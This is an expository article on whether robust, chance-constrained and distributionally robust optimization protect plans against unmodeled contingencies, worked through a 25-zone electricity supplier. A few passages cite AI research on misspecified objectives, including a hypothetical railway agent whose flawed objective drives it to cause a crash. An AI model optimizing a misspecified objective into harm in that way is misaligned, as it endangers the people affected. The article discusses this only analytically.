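# Do robust and distributionally robust optimization protect against unmodeled contingencies?

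## Background: why an optimized plan has little spare margin, and what an unmodeled contingency is

Mathematical optimization methods choose the best plan, by a stated measure such as cost or profit, among those that meet stated conditions. Firms use them to mix animal feed, schedule factories and route freight, and electricity suppliers use them to decide how much capacity to buy. Most of the inputs, such as next year's demand, are estimates. Robust optimization deals with this by looking for a plan that stays workable for every input value in a set the planner fixes in advance. Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2010), in *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, trace the field's rapid growth to work from the late 1990s. Two related methods use probabilities. Chance constraints let a plan fail with a small stated probability, and distributionally robust optimization guards against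 errors in the probabilities themselves.

Robust and distributionally robust optimization protect a plan against whatever uncertainty the planner wrote into the problem, and the planner can calculate how much performance this protection sacrifices. It is much less clear how well they protect against events left out of the problem, and people have long suspected that a well-optimized plan fares worse than a sloppy one when such an event occurs.

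### A supplier with 25 zones

Suppose a supplier must buy electricity capacity for 25 zones and forecasts that each will need 40 megawatts (MW). Capacity costs $c$ per MW, and the supplier assumes that any MW it buys can serve any zone. Write $x$ for the amount it buys and $d_i$ for the demand of zone $i$. The supplier's problem is then to

$$\text{minimize } c\,x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{25}, \qquad d_i = 40.$$

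The quantity $cx$ is the objective, and the inequality is a constraint. A plan is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. The forecasts add up to 1,000 MW, so buying 1,100 MW is feasible. It leaves a margin (or slack) of 100 MW, the amount by which the plan exceeds what the constraint requires, but it costs $100c$ more than necessary. The cheapest feasible plan buys exactly 1,000 MW and has zero margin. This is the nominal plan, which is optimal if every input takes its forecast value. Under this plan, if one zone draws 41 MW while the others draw their 40, the supplier is 1 MW short.

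### Why the optimum lies at a corner

The same thing happens, less obviously, in problems with more than one variable. The textbook *Applied Mathematical Programming Using Algebraic Systems* (2023) gives the example of a shop that converts vans. A fancy van earns 2,000 dollars and takes 25 hours of labor, and a fine van earns 1,700 dollars and takes 20 hours. Each week the shop has room for 12 vans and 280 hours of labor, from seven people working 40 hours each. The most profitable plan is eight fancy vans and four fine ones, which uses all the space and labor. In the model, which allows fractions of a van, leaving one place idle would lower profit by 800 dollars, and leaving one hour idle would lower it by 60. If one worker misses an eight-hour day, the shop cannot carry out its plan. Holding those eight hours in reserve would have cost 480 dollars out of a profit of 22,800, and nothing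 in the model would justify that loss.

The van problem is a linear program because its objective and constraints involve only sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers. The feasible plans of a linear program form a region with flat sides, one for each constraint that isn't redundant. A plan on one of these sides meets that constraint with equality, so the constraint is binding and has no margin. The lecture notes *LP Formulation and Geometry* define a corner, in a problem with $n$ variables, as a feasible point where $n$ independent constraints bind. They then prove that if the region has a corner and an optimal plan exists, some optimal plan is a corner.

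At a plan that is not a corner, fewer than $n$ independent constraints bind, so we can move a short distance in either direction along some line through the plan and stay feasible. Cost changes at a constant rate along that line. If the rate is not zero, moving in one of the two directions lowers the cost, so the plan was not optimal. If the rate is zero, we can move along the line without changing the cost until another constraint binds, and repeat this until we reach a corner.

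This result is weaker than it may look, because some of the $n$ binding constraints can be trivial, such as the rule that the shop cannot convert a negative number of vans, and a large model may leave plenty of slack in other constraints. But the optimal plan leaves no slack in a resource when having a little more of it would improve the objective. In nonlinear problems the optimum can lie well inside the feasible region, for instance when machines wear out faster near their limits and the objective counts that wear, so that keeping some margin improves the objective.

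Small errors in the inputs can hurt a plan fitted exactly to those inputs. Bertsimas and colleagues built portfolios of ten assets from 300 past monthly returns, some by exact optimization and others by robust approximations. When they changed every return by a random amount of at most 1%, the probability of losing money rose by as much as 5 to 6 percentage points for the exactly optimized portfolios. With changes of up to 2%, at least one robust approach beat the exact portfolio in every comparison. This was a single random trial, though they describe such results as typical.

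### The margin-consumption argument

One can generalize from the supplier and the van shop to a claim about optimizers as such, the margin-consumption argument:

1. The optimizer returns a plan with the lowest cost among those that satisfy its constraints.
2. No constraint requires a certain margin, and the objective gives no credit for it.
3. The margin costs something: for any feasible plan that keeps part of it, there is another feasible plan that keeps less of it and costs less.
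4. The optimizer is capable enough to find a cheaper feasible plan whenever one exists.

Conclusion: the plan that the optimizer returns keeps none of that margin.

If the returned plan kept any spare margin, a cheaper feasible plan would exist and the optimizer would have found it. The premises therefore imply that the plan has no spare margin, but they don't imply that this is harmful. To show harm, we also need to claim that events outside the model will sometimes require the missing margin. A planner who believes the model is complete can accept the whole argument and consider the lack of margin efficient.

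The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) made a closely related observation in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment published on Edge.org. When a system optimizes a function of $n$ variables but the objective depends on only $k$ of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and the solution may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. Russell was writing about advanced AI. In the longer extract in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he identifies the main danger as high-quality decisions that serve a utility function not quite matched to human values. But his observation about unconstrained variables applies equally to a supplier using a spreadsheet.

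Russell's qualifier "often" is needed because the optimization doesn't push a variable in any direction if it is unconnected to anything in the objective, so its final value is arbitrary. A variable goes to an extreme when it competes with something in the objective, as spare capacity competes with cost.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models that competition. A person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only $J$ of them, with $J < L$. The attributes share one resource constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ strictly increases with every attribute, so more of any attribute uses up some of the common resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above its minimum, lowering it slightly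 would free some of the resource, which the machine could use to increase an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

They note that this outcome need not be bad, and they give separate conditions under which it does arbitrarily large harm. Their example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but optimize only revenue and engagement. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls as the optimizer keeps diverting resources from diversity and well-being. A planner who watched only the early stage would conclude that cutting back on the omitted attributes did no harm.

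*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's 2026 argument that the model covers only objectives that leave attributes out entirely. An objective can also include every attribute and be wrong about some. The paper analyzes such objectives, using the example of an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. The agent values three of the four possible outcomes correctly but rates the fourth, a crash, highest, so a powerful enough optimizer brings about the crash. The paper proves that in a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, an error about a single outcome is enough for such an objective to exist. The result shows that a check on the objective can miss such an error, but it does not estimate how often that happens. A supplier therefore cannot solve the problem just by including reserve capacity in the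 objective, since it may price the reserve too low.

A looser version of the argument applies to organizations that don't use formal optimization. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that people and organizations drift toward the boundary of safe performance as they try to save effort and cost, as *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* recounts. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) makes the same point about train timetables, airline schedules and bank capital, and adds that delays pile up without limit unless the buffer is above a critical size. Competition pushes operators to shrink the buffer until a major breakdown occurs, regulators step in, and the cycle starts again. According to *Expert Assessment* (2025), AI-driven optimization is likely to erode resilience in a similar way, because redundancy usually conflicts with short-term efficiency. This erosion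 is less certain than the formal argument's conclusion, because it is only a tendency, and regulators and memories of the last accident work against it.

### Where the argument fails

The formal argument doesn't always hold, because its premises can be false. Some problems have more than one optimal plan. In an example from *Applied Mathematical Programming Using Algebraic Systems*, a planner who maximizes $25X_1 + 50X_2$ subject to $X_1 + 2X_2 \le 100$ does equally well with 100 units of $X_1$ or 50 units of $X_2$. Similarly, suppose the supplier can choose between two contracts at the same price per MW, one with plants that all depend on a single transmission line and one with plants on separate lines. The optimizer may happen to return the contract with separate lines, which gives a margin against line failure at no extra cost. But if the single-line contract becomes a cent cheaper, the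 optimizer will choose it and the plan will lose that margin.

Other margins remain because removing them saves nothing. If the only contract on offer has a minimum of 1,100 MW and the supplier cannot resell the surplus, the extra 100 MW stays in the plan. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not cover this case because they assume that every attribute draws on the shared resource. Similarly, if capacity comes only in blocks of 300 MW, the supplier has to buy four and has 200 MW to spare.

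People do not always do what the optimizer recommends. *Applied Mathematical Programming Using Algebraic Systems* says that few decision makers let a model decide for them, and advises treating a model's solution as a suggestion that one should not always follow. A manager who orders 1,100 MW when the model recommends 1,000 has restored some margin. That margin is a real defense, but it comes from the manager rather than the optimizer, and it weakens as organizations let the software place the order.

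### Three kinds of unmodeled contingency

An unmodeled contingency is an event that the model leaves out. Models leave events out in different ways, and it will matter which.

The simplest omission is a value outside the assumed range. Suppose the supplier assumes that demand in each zone will stay below a ceiling somewhat above 40 MW, and buys enough capacity for every case within those ceilings. Then a data center opens in zone 7 and demand there reaches 90 MW. The model has a variable for zone 7's demand, but the range assumed for it doesn't include 90 MW.

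An ignored dependence is harder to notice, because every input can look normal. If the 25 demands vary independently and equally, the standard deviation of the total is only five times that of one zone, since high demand in some zones offsets low demand in others. If a heat wave moves demand in all the zones together, the standard deviation of the total rises to 25 times that of one zone. Each zone may then stay inside its range while the total reaches a level the planner had dismissed as practically impossible. Much of the theory assumes independence. Iancu (2024), in *Introduction to Robust Optimization*, lists it among the conditions for the probability guarantees of several standard uncertainty sets, the sets of input values for which a robust plan must remain feasible.

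In the remaining case, the model has no variable for what goes wrong. A protective relay with a faulty setting disconnects plants that supply 200 MW. Demand is 40 MW in every zone, as forecast, but the supplier can deliver only 800 of the 1,000 MW it paid for. The model has 25 inputs for demand and none for whether purchased capacity arrives, so the planner could widen every demand range and still not include this event. *Applied Mathematical Programming Using Algebraic Systems* recommends varying the estimated inputs to see how the solution responds, which helps little here because a planner can vary only the inputs that the model has.

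A margin held for one purpose can also serve another. If the supplier had held more than 200 MW in reserve against high demand, it could also have withstood the relay fault. Incidental protection is protection against an event the margin was not held for. Its extent depends on the physical details. If the fault had cut the only line into zone 12, no amount of spare capacity elsewhere would have kept that zone supplied.

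### What would count as an answer

A method overcomes the margin-consumption argument if it protects against events nobody listed. If it protects only against listed events, it moves the problem to the choice of list, which the planner must make with the same incomplete knowledge as before. This second outcome is a serious possibility because a robust plan also comes from an optimizer. Once the optimizer has covered the listed cases at least cost, the four premises apply again to any margin beyond them. Incidental protection against unlisted events may reduce the problem, to the extent that it stays in the plan.

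Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. A theorem establishes exactly how far a guarantee extends under its assumptions, but it cannot establish that those assumptions will hold during next summer's heat wave. A model system, a simplified case small enough to analyze completely, can show that an effect is possible, such as protection against one hazard raising exposure to another, but not how common it is. Experiments measure how particular plans perform under disturbances that the optimizer did not take into account, but only disturbances that the experimenter thought of. Field cases such as power failures do include events that nobody foresaw, but there is no second grid that went through the same day under a different plan to compare them with. Investigators also write long reports about blackouts and very few about days when an unplanned margin prevented one.

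## Robust optimization: the guarantee and its price

Robust optimization removes one premise of the margin-consumption argument, that no constraint requires the margin. A plan without enough margin for the worst case in the uncertainty set is infeasible, so the optimizer can no longer cut that margin to save money.

### What a robust plan has to satisfy

Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2021), in *Robust Optimization*, call a plan robust feasible if it satisfies every constraint at every point of the uncertainty set. The robust counterpart of a problem is the problem of finding the robust feasible plan with the lowest worst-case cost. This definition rests on three assumptions. The planner has to commit to a plan before learning the true inputs. No constraint violation, however small, is acceptable while the inputs lie in the set. The planner is responsible for the consequences "when, and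 only when" the inputs lie in the set. For inputs outside it, "all bets are off", according to the slides of Stanford's *Lecture 18 : Robust Optimization* (2025).

Suppose the supplier concludes from past forecasts that demand in each zone can differ from 40 MW by up to 10 MW in either direction. Write $d_i = 40 + 10 z_i$, where $z_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, and let $Z$ be the set of combinations $(z_1, \dots, z_{25})$ that the supplier wants to withstand. The robust counterpart is

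$$\text{minimize } c\,x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge \sum_{i=1}^{25} (40 + 10 z_i) \quad \text{for every } z \in Z.$$

This is an infinite list of inequalities, one for each $z$. But $x$ is the same number in all of them, so if it satisfies the inequality with the largest right-hand side, it satisfies the rest. The whole list therefore reduces to

$$x \ge 1{,}000 + 10 \max_{z \in Z} \sum_{i=1}^{25} z_i.$$

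The same step works for any linear constraint $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$ with uncertain coefficients. Write $a_j = \bar a_j + \hat a_j z_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the forecast and $\hat a_j$ the largest deviation. The constraint holds throughout $Z$ exactly when

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \max_{z \in Z} \sum_j \hat a_j x_j z_j \le b.$$

The maximum is the reserve the plan must include as protection. It changes with the plan, so the planner can't compute it once in advance and needs an explicit formula, which all the classic uncertainty sets have.

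Whatever the set, it follows from the definition that the cheapest robust plan has no margin left in the set's worst case, for the same reason that the nominal plan has none at the forecast. A robust plan for a linear problem also covers every mixture of the cases in the set, as Ben-Tal and colleagues prove. If the supplier lists one case with high demand in the east and another with high demand in the west, the plan also works on a day halfway between them. This protects against some cases nobody listed, but the protection is modest because a mixture never requires more than the worst case in it.

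How the planner writes the constraints matters more in robust optimization than in ordinary optimization. With exact forecasts, "supply equals demand" and "supply is at least demand" lead to the same cheapest plan. When demand is uncertain, no fixed supply can equal every possible demand, so the equality constraint has no robust solution.

Each constraint must also hold in its own worst case. If capacity could not move between zones, the supplier would need 50 MW in each, or 1,250 MW in total, even if it were certain that only a few zones could have high demand at once.

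### Soyster's box

The operations researcher A. L. Soyster proposed the first method of this kind in 1973. In its simplest form, it lets every input take its worst value at the same time. The uncertainty set is a box, $Z = \{z : |z_j| \le 1 \text{ for all } j\}$. To find the worst case, set each $z_j$ to $1$ or $-1$, whichever makes its term positive. The robust constraint becomes

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \sum_j \hat a_j |x_j| \le b,$$

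and a planner can turn it into ordinary linear inequalities by replacing each $|x_j|$ with a variable $y_j$ that satisfies $-y_j \le x_j \le y_j$.

In the supplier's worst case, all 25 zones reach 50 MW together, so it must buy 1,250 MW. As Iancu points out, this guarantee needs no assumption about how the inputs depend on one another. It holds with certainty as long as every input stays in its range.

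Ben-Tal and colleagues know of only two publications on the idea in the following two decades. The usual complaint is that the box is too conservative, since 25 zones with unrelated demand would almost never peak at the same time.

### Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's ellipsoid

In the late 1990s Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski, and independently Laurent El Ghaoui and colleagues, proposed sets that leave out the corners of the box, where many inputs are extreme at once. The simplest is $Z = \{z : \sum_j z_j^2 \le \Omega^2\}$, a ball of radius $\Omega$, which becomes an ellipsoid when the planner converts it back into the original units. The worst $z$ points in the same direction as the vector with entries $\hat a_j x_j$, which gives

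$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Omega \sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2 x_j^2} \le b.$$

If the $z_j$ are independent, symmetric around zero, and always between $-1$ and $1$, the probability of violating this constraint is at most $e^{-\Omega^2/2}$. With $\Omega = 3$, this bound is about 1.1%, and the supplier must hold $3 \times \sqrt{25 \times 10^2} = 150$ MW above the forecast total, or 1,150 MW altogether.

The square root makes the constraint nonlinear. Solvers handle it well when the variables can take any value, but it is less convenient when the supplier has to buy capacity in whole blocks.

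### Bertsimas and Sim's budget

Bertsimas and Sim (2001), in *The Price of Robustness*, wanted the same control over risk with only linear constraints. They kept the range of each input and added a budget of uncertainty, $\Gamma$, which limits how many inputs can reach their worst values at once:

$$Z = \Big\{z : |z_j| \le 1 \text{ for all } j, \ \sum_j |z_j| \le \Gamma\Big\}.$$

Setting $\Gamma = 0$ gives the nominal problem, and setting $\Gamma$ to the number of uncertain inputs gives Soyster's box. For whole-number values in between, the protection is the sum of the $\Gamma$ largest terms $\hat a_j |x_j|$. The supplier chooses $\Gamma = 15$. At worst, 15 zones draw 50 MW each and the other ten draw 40 MW each, so it must buy $1{,}000 + 15 \times 10 = 1{,}150$ MW.

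There are 3,268,760 ways to choose 15 zones out of 25, and in a problem with unequal zones a planner could not write an inequality for each. Bertsimas and Sim use linear programming duality, which replaces a maximum with an equivalent minimum, to avoid the list. They introduce a new variable $q$ and one variable $p_j$ for each uncertain coefficient, and require

$$\sum_j \bar a_j x_j + \Gamma q + \sum_j p_j \le b, \qquad q + p_j \ge \hat a_j |x_j|, \qquad q, p_j \ge 0.$$

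This is enough because each term $\hat a_j |x_j|$ is at most $q + p_j$, so any $\Gamma$ of them sum to at most $\Gamma q + \sum_j p_j$, the amount set aside in the first inequality. Conversely, duality guarantees that suitable $q$ and $p_j$ exist whenever a plan has enough protection. For the supplier, $q = 10$ with every $p_i = 0$ sets aside 150 MW, which covers all three million cases.

More than 15 zones might run high on the same day, so Bertsimas and Sim also bound the probability that the plan fails. Suppose the $n$ deviations are independent and symmetric and stay within their ranges. For any positive number $\theta$, Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can be much larger than its average, gives

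$$P\Big(\sum_i z_i \ge \Gamma\Big) \le \frac{E\big[e^{\theta \sum_i z_i}\big]}{e^{\theta \Gamma}}.$$

Because the inputs are independent, the expectation splits into a product of $n$ factors, one for each input. Symmetry and the limited range keep each factor below $e^{\theta^2/2}$. The probability is therefore at most $e^{n\theta^2/2 - \theta\Gamma}$. Choosing $\theta = \Gamma/n$ minimizes this bound, giving $e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$. For the supplier, the bound is $e^{-15^2/(2 \cdot 25)}$, again about 1.1%.

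The ellipsoid and the budget give the supplier the same requirement and the same bound because its zones are identical and it cares only about their total. The two can differ when the terms have different sizes. Bertsimas and Sim compare the amounts of protection at equal probability bounds. They find that the ellipsoid can require less by a factor that grows with the fourth root of $n$, while the budget's advantage never exceeds a constant factor that depends on the probability bound. For terms of random size, the two amounts are of the same order, and they call the comparison inconclusive.

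### What the protection costs

The price of robustness is the nominal performance the planner gives up. The supplier pays 25% more than in the nominal plan if it uses the box, and 15% more with a budget of 15. Each further unit of budget adds another 1%. Raising the budget from 15 to 20 would lower the probability bound from 1.1% to about 0.03%.

Bertsimas and Sim's own example has a better trade-off. They chose the most valuable cargo from 200 items, under a weight limit of 4,000, when each item could weigh up to 10% more or less than expected. The best cargo was worth 5,592 without protection and 5,283 with full protection, a loss of 5.5%. With a budget of 36.8, the loss was 1.54%, and the probability of exceeding the weight limit was at most 0.57%.

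The savings come from errors in the inputs canceling out, so they are largest when a constraint contains many uncertain inputs. To keep the violation probability below 1%, a constraint with 2,000 uncertain inputs needs a budget of about 105, or 5% of the total, while a constraint with five needs the full box. On PILOT4, a planning problem from the NETLIB collection of test cases, no constraint had more than 29 uncertain coefficients. When Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of up to 2%, protecting against the full box worsened the objective by 7.11%, and accepting a violation probability of about 2.3% only reduced this loss to 6.90%. The loss also depends on the size of the errors. Ben-Tal and colleagues reported that with errors of 0.1%, it was below 1% on every problem in the collection.

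A robust plan sometimes makes different choices from the nominal plan instead of just adding a safety margin to it. In an example from the same book, a drug company can extract an active agent from either of two raw materials. The agent content of the first can vary by 0.5% and that of the second by 2%, but the second is slightly cheaper per gram of agent. The nominal plan uses only the second and has a projected profit of 8,820 dollars. If the agent content is 2% lower than expected, the company has to produce less and its profit falls by 21%, to 6,929 dollars. The robust plan uses only the first material and earns 8,295 dollars in every case, so robustness costs about 6% of the nominal plan's projected profit.

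The robust plan switches materials because that costs less than holding a larger reserve. If the materials contain the expected amount of agent, the plan provides about 0.5% more than the company needs. Staying with the second material and buying enough of it to be safe would have given a surplus of about 2%. If an equipment fault, which the model leaves out, then wasted 1% of the agent, this less profitable plan would normally still have supplied enough, while the robust plan would have fallen short. Robust optimization favors inputs with narrow stated ranges partly because they need less margin.

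Bertsimas and Sim also ran an experiment in which they divided money among 150 stocks with independent returns, where stocks with higher expected returns were also riskier. At first, raising the uncertainty budget spread the money over more stocks. Above a budget of about 41, the optimal portfolio suddenly put everything into the single stock with the best worst-case return. In 10,000 simulations, this raised the lowest return only from 12.5% to 12.7% and cut the average from 16.8% to 15.0%. The portfolio with the most protection against the uncertainty set therefore depends on one company, whose bankruptcy the set does not include.

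### Events outside the set

The table gives the spare capacity or shortfall, in MW, of the supplier's plans under the unmodeled contingencies from the previous section and a cold spell that raises demand everywhere.

| Event | Nominal plan (1,000 MW) | Budget of 15 (1,150 MW) | Box (1,250 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone 7 draws 90 MW, the others 40 MW | 50 short | 100 spare | 200 spare |
| A cold spell raises all 25 zones to 50 MW | 250 short | 100 short | 0 spare |
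| Plants supplying 200 MW disconnect, demand as forecast | 200 short | 50 short | 50 spare |
| The only line into zone 12 fails, demand as forecast | 40 short in zone 12 | 40 short in zone 12 | 40 short in zone 12 |

The new data center in zone 7 pushes demand there far above its range of 30 to 50 MW, so the guarantee no longer applies. The plan with a budget of 15 still works because it can supply any pattern of demand totaling up to 1,150 MW, including many outside the uncertainty set. Even with the data center, ten other zones could reach 50 MW on the same day without causing a shortage. This assumes that any MW can serve any zone. If each zone had its own 50 MW and could not share it, the supplier would own 1,250 MW and still be 40 MW short in zone 7.

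In the cold spell, every zone stays within its range, but 25 zones reach the top of it and the budget allows for only 15, so the guarantee does not apply. The 1.1% bound does not apply either, because its proof uses independence between zones to split the expectation into separate factors. The true probability that demand exceeds 1,150 MW can be much higher. It would be 20% if a single weather variable moved all the zones together and was equally likely to take any value between its extremes.

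The method can account for a common cause once the planner has thought of it. Bertsimas and Sim give a version of their model in which a few independent sources each affect many inputs, and the budget limits how many sources can take their worst values at once. Suppose that 5 MW of each zone's possible deviation comes from shared weather and the other 5 MW from local causes, which makes 26 sources. With a budget of 15, the worst case combines the weather, which adds 125 MW, with local peaks in 14 zones, which add 70 MW. The supplier has to buy 1,195 MW, and the bound on the probability of failure is about 1.3%.

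None of these models has a variable for the plant failure, but the extra 150 MW still reduces the shortfall from 200 MW to 50 MW. This incidental protection is less reliable than the table suggests, because the row assumes forecast demand. If 15 zones are already at 50 MW when the plants disconnect, the extra 150 MW is already in use and the supplier falls the full 200 MW short.

The robust plans do no better than the nominal plan when zone 12 loses its only line. Protecting the zone would require a second line or a generator there, and neither is an option in the model.

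### Why incidental protection can shrink

The size of the incidental margin depends on the uncertainty about demand, not on the risk of a plant failure. Suppose a new forecasting system cuts the largest deviation in each zone from 10 MW to 4 MW. With the same budget of 15 and the same 1.1% bound, the supplier now needs only $1{,}000 + 15 \times 4 = 1{,}060$ MW. The price of robustness falls from 15% to 6%, and the plan improves by every measure in the model. But the plants are as likely to fail as before, and if plants supplying 200 MW disconnect, the supplier is now 140 MW short instead of 50 MW.

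A sharper probability bound can have the same effect. Bertsimas and Sim also prove one under the same assumptions, and for the supplier it gives about 0.2% with a budget of 15 and 0.7% with a budget of 13. A supplier that accepts 1.1% can therefore buy 1,130 MW, which is 20 MW less than before, and stay below its limit. The first plan included those 20 MW only because its bound was loose, but they would have helped after the plant failure.

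The margin-consumption argument also applies to capacity beyond what the robust constraint requires. The incidental protection lasts only while demand is hard to predict and spare capacity is the cheapest way to handle that uncertainty.

A planner can keep the uncertainty set wider than the forecasts justify. Ben-Tal and colleagues count this as an advantage of the method and compare it to engineers thickening the bars of a railroad bridge by 30 to 50% to allow for modeling errors and rare conditions. If the supplier kept using deviations of 10 MW after its forecasts improved, it would keep its 1,150 MW, but it would have to defend a range that its own data no longer support and pay an extra 9% of nominal cost for it. Widening the demand ranges also adds only capacity, which would not make zone 12 any safer.

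### Plans that share a worst case

A robust counterpart may have several optimal plans that leave different margins on ordinary days. Suppose two contracts cost the same. The first provides 1,150 MW at all times. The second relies on gas turbines that produce more in cold weather, when demand is also high. Its supply rises steadily from 1,050 MW when demand is 1,000 MW to 1,150 MW when demand is 1,150 MW. Both contracts cover every case that a budget of 15 allows, so both are optimal. When demand matches the forecast of 1,000 MW, the first leaves 150 MW spare and the second 50 MW. If plants supplying 200 MW then disconnect, the shortfall is 50 MW with the first contract and 150 MW with the second.

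*Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (Iancu and Trichakis, 2014) showed that standard robust optimization can return the inferior plan in a tie like this. A plan with the best possible worst case is Pareto robustly optimal if no other such plan does at least as well at every point of the uncertainty set and strictly better at some point. The comparison can use either cost or the slack in the plans' constraints, and the constant contract beats the turbines on slack.

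Finding such a plan takes a second optimization. The planner first computes the best worst-case value, then picks, among the plans that achieve it, the one that does best in a scenario from the interior of the uncertainty set, such as the forecast. *Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019), citing Iancu and Trichakis, reports that the result is Pareto robustly optimal for linear problems. The second step does not worsen the worst case. But it compares plans only on scenarios in that set, and it favors spare capacity only if the planner chooses slack as the criterion.

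If the criterion is cost, the second step can remove margin. *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to plans that adapt to new information. In its example, two parts of a tumor each need a radiation dose between 50 and 60 units. Doctors deliver the dose in two stages of 20 to 40 units each and take a measurement in between to learn the exact requirement. The aim is to limit the dose to healthy tissue, which receives a fixed fraction of the total. Every plan has to allow for 60 units, so many plans tie in the worst case. A fixed plan of 35 units followed by 25 always delivers 60, but a plan that starts with 25 and then adds only what the measurement calls for delivers 50 when both parts need 50.

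If the measurement is accurate, the adaptive plan is never worse than the fixed plan at any point of the set, and the paper correctly describes such plans as improving performance "without any associated drawbacks". If the measurement shows 50 units when the tumor needs 55, the fixed plan still delivers enough and the adaptive plan falls 5 units short. The fixed plan's extra dose harms healthy tissue whenever the tumor needs less than 60 units, but it is also the only margin against a wrong measurement.

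## Chance constraints: what happens in the cases left unprotected

The supplier that chose a budget of uncertainty started from a set of demands and then found that its plan would fail with a probability of at most 1.1%. With a chance constraint, the planner starts from the probability. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, developed the method on an industrial planning problem. For the supplier, a chance constraint that allows a 2% probability of shortage is

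$$P(x \ge d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{25}) \ge 0.98.$$

The planner requires $P(f(x,\xi) \le 0) \ge 1-\alpha$, where $\xi$ stands for the uncertain inputs, $f$ is positive when the plan $x$ fails, and $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of failure. If $\alpha$ is zero, the plan has to work throughout the support, the set of outcomes that are possible under the model, so the problem becomes robust optimization over that set.

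A probability limit makes most sense for decisions repeated many times. Ben-Tal and colleagues contrast a call center, where the limit translates into a share of dissatisfied callers, with a pension fund, which each customer joins only once.

### One limit for each zone or one for all of them

If each zone had its own capacity, the supplier would face 25 constraints instead of one, and the 2% allowance could apply to each zone separately or to all 25 together. Individual chance constraints require each zone to avoid a shortage with a probability of at least 98%. If the zones are independent and each uses its full allowance, the probability that at least one is short is $1 - 0.98^{25}$, or about 40%. A joint chance constraint requires a probability of at least 98% that no zone is short. *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* is an early mathematical treatment of this stricter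 version.

A planner can guarantee the joint limit of 2% by limiting each of the 25 zones to a failure probability of 2%/25, or 0.08%, because the probability that at least one zone fails is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. This works however the zones' failures are related, but it requires more capacity than necessary when zones tend to fail together.

### Why planners replace the exact constraint

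The probability of violating a chance constraint is hard to compute. Even if the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed, no known algorithm can compute it both accurately and quickly in large problems. Simulation is an alternative, but Ben-Tal and colleagues consider it impractical for violation probabilities of about 0.01% or less.

A mixture of two feasible plans can also be infeasible, which is a problem for efficient solvers because they rely on every such mixture being feasible. Suppose that zones 3 and 9 draw 40 MW each, that each depends on a single line, and that each line fails independently 2% of the time. The supplier has 40 MW of local generators to place and must keep the chance that at least one zone has a shortage to 2% or less. Putting all the generators in zone 3 meets this limit, because a shortage then occurs only when zone 9's line fails. Putting them all in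 zone 9 works equally well. But putting 20 MW in each zone causes a shortage whenever either line fails, which happens almost 4% of the time.

Both difficulties disappear if the inputs follow a joint normal distribution and $\alpha$ is below one half. In most other cases, planners use a safe approximation, which replaces the chance constraint with easier constraints strict enough that any plan satisfying them also satisfies the original. The budget and ellipsoid sets can both serve this purpose. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, point out that such approximations stay practical even for very small $\alpha$, but need assumptions about the inputs, typically independence.

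A safe approximation usually leads to more capacity than the chance constraint requires. If demand in each zone were independent and uniform between 30 and 50 MW, about 1,060 MW would keep the probability of shortage at 2%. The smallest whole-number budget with a simple bound below 2% is 14, which requires 1,140 MW. Like using a sharper bound, solving the exact problem would remove these 80 MW of incidental protection.

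### Sampled scenarios

In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) proposed drawing $N$ scenarios at random and finding the cheapest plan that works in all of them. If the supplier uses past days as scenarios, it buys enough to meet the highest total demand in its records.

To see why this gives a guarantee, suppose the supplier has records of $N$ days and another day arrives. If all $N+1$ days are independent draws from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest demand. The new day causes a shortage only if its demand is the highest, which has probability $1/(N+1)$. With 49 days of records, the supplier's average probability of a shortage is 2%. A convex problem with $n$ decision variables has at most $n$ scenarios whose removal would change the optimal plan, so the same reasoning gives an average failure probability of at most $n/(N+1)$.

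This is an average over all the records the supplier might have had, and an unlucky record can produce a worse plan. Write $V$ for the true failure probability of the plan. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that

$$P(V > \alpha) \le \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \binom{N}{i} \alpha^i (1-\alpha)^{N-i},$$

and that no better bound holds for all convex problems. For the supplier, $n = 1$ and the right-hand side is $0.98^N$. It therefore needs 228 days to be 99% confident that its plan fails at most 2% of the time. The original bound from Calafiore and Campi would have required 4,999. The number of scenarios still grows quickly as $\alpha$ shrinks. With ten variables and 99.999% confidence, a limit of 1% takes 2,942 scenarios and a limit of 0.1% takes 29,513.

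The guarantee holds for any distribution, even if the planner doesn't know it. Demands in different zones can depend on each other in any way, because each scenario records a whole day. The guarantee therefore doesn't need the independence assumption that made the budget's 1.1% bound fail in the cold spell.

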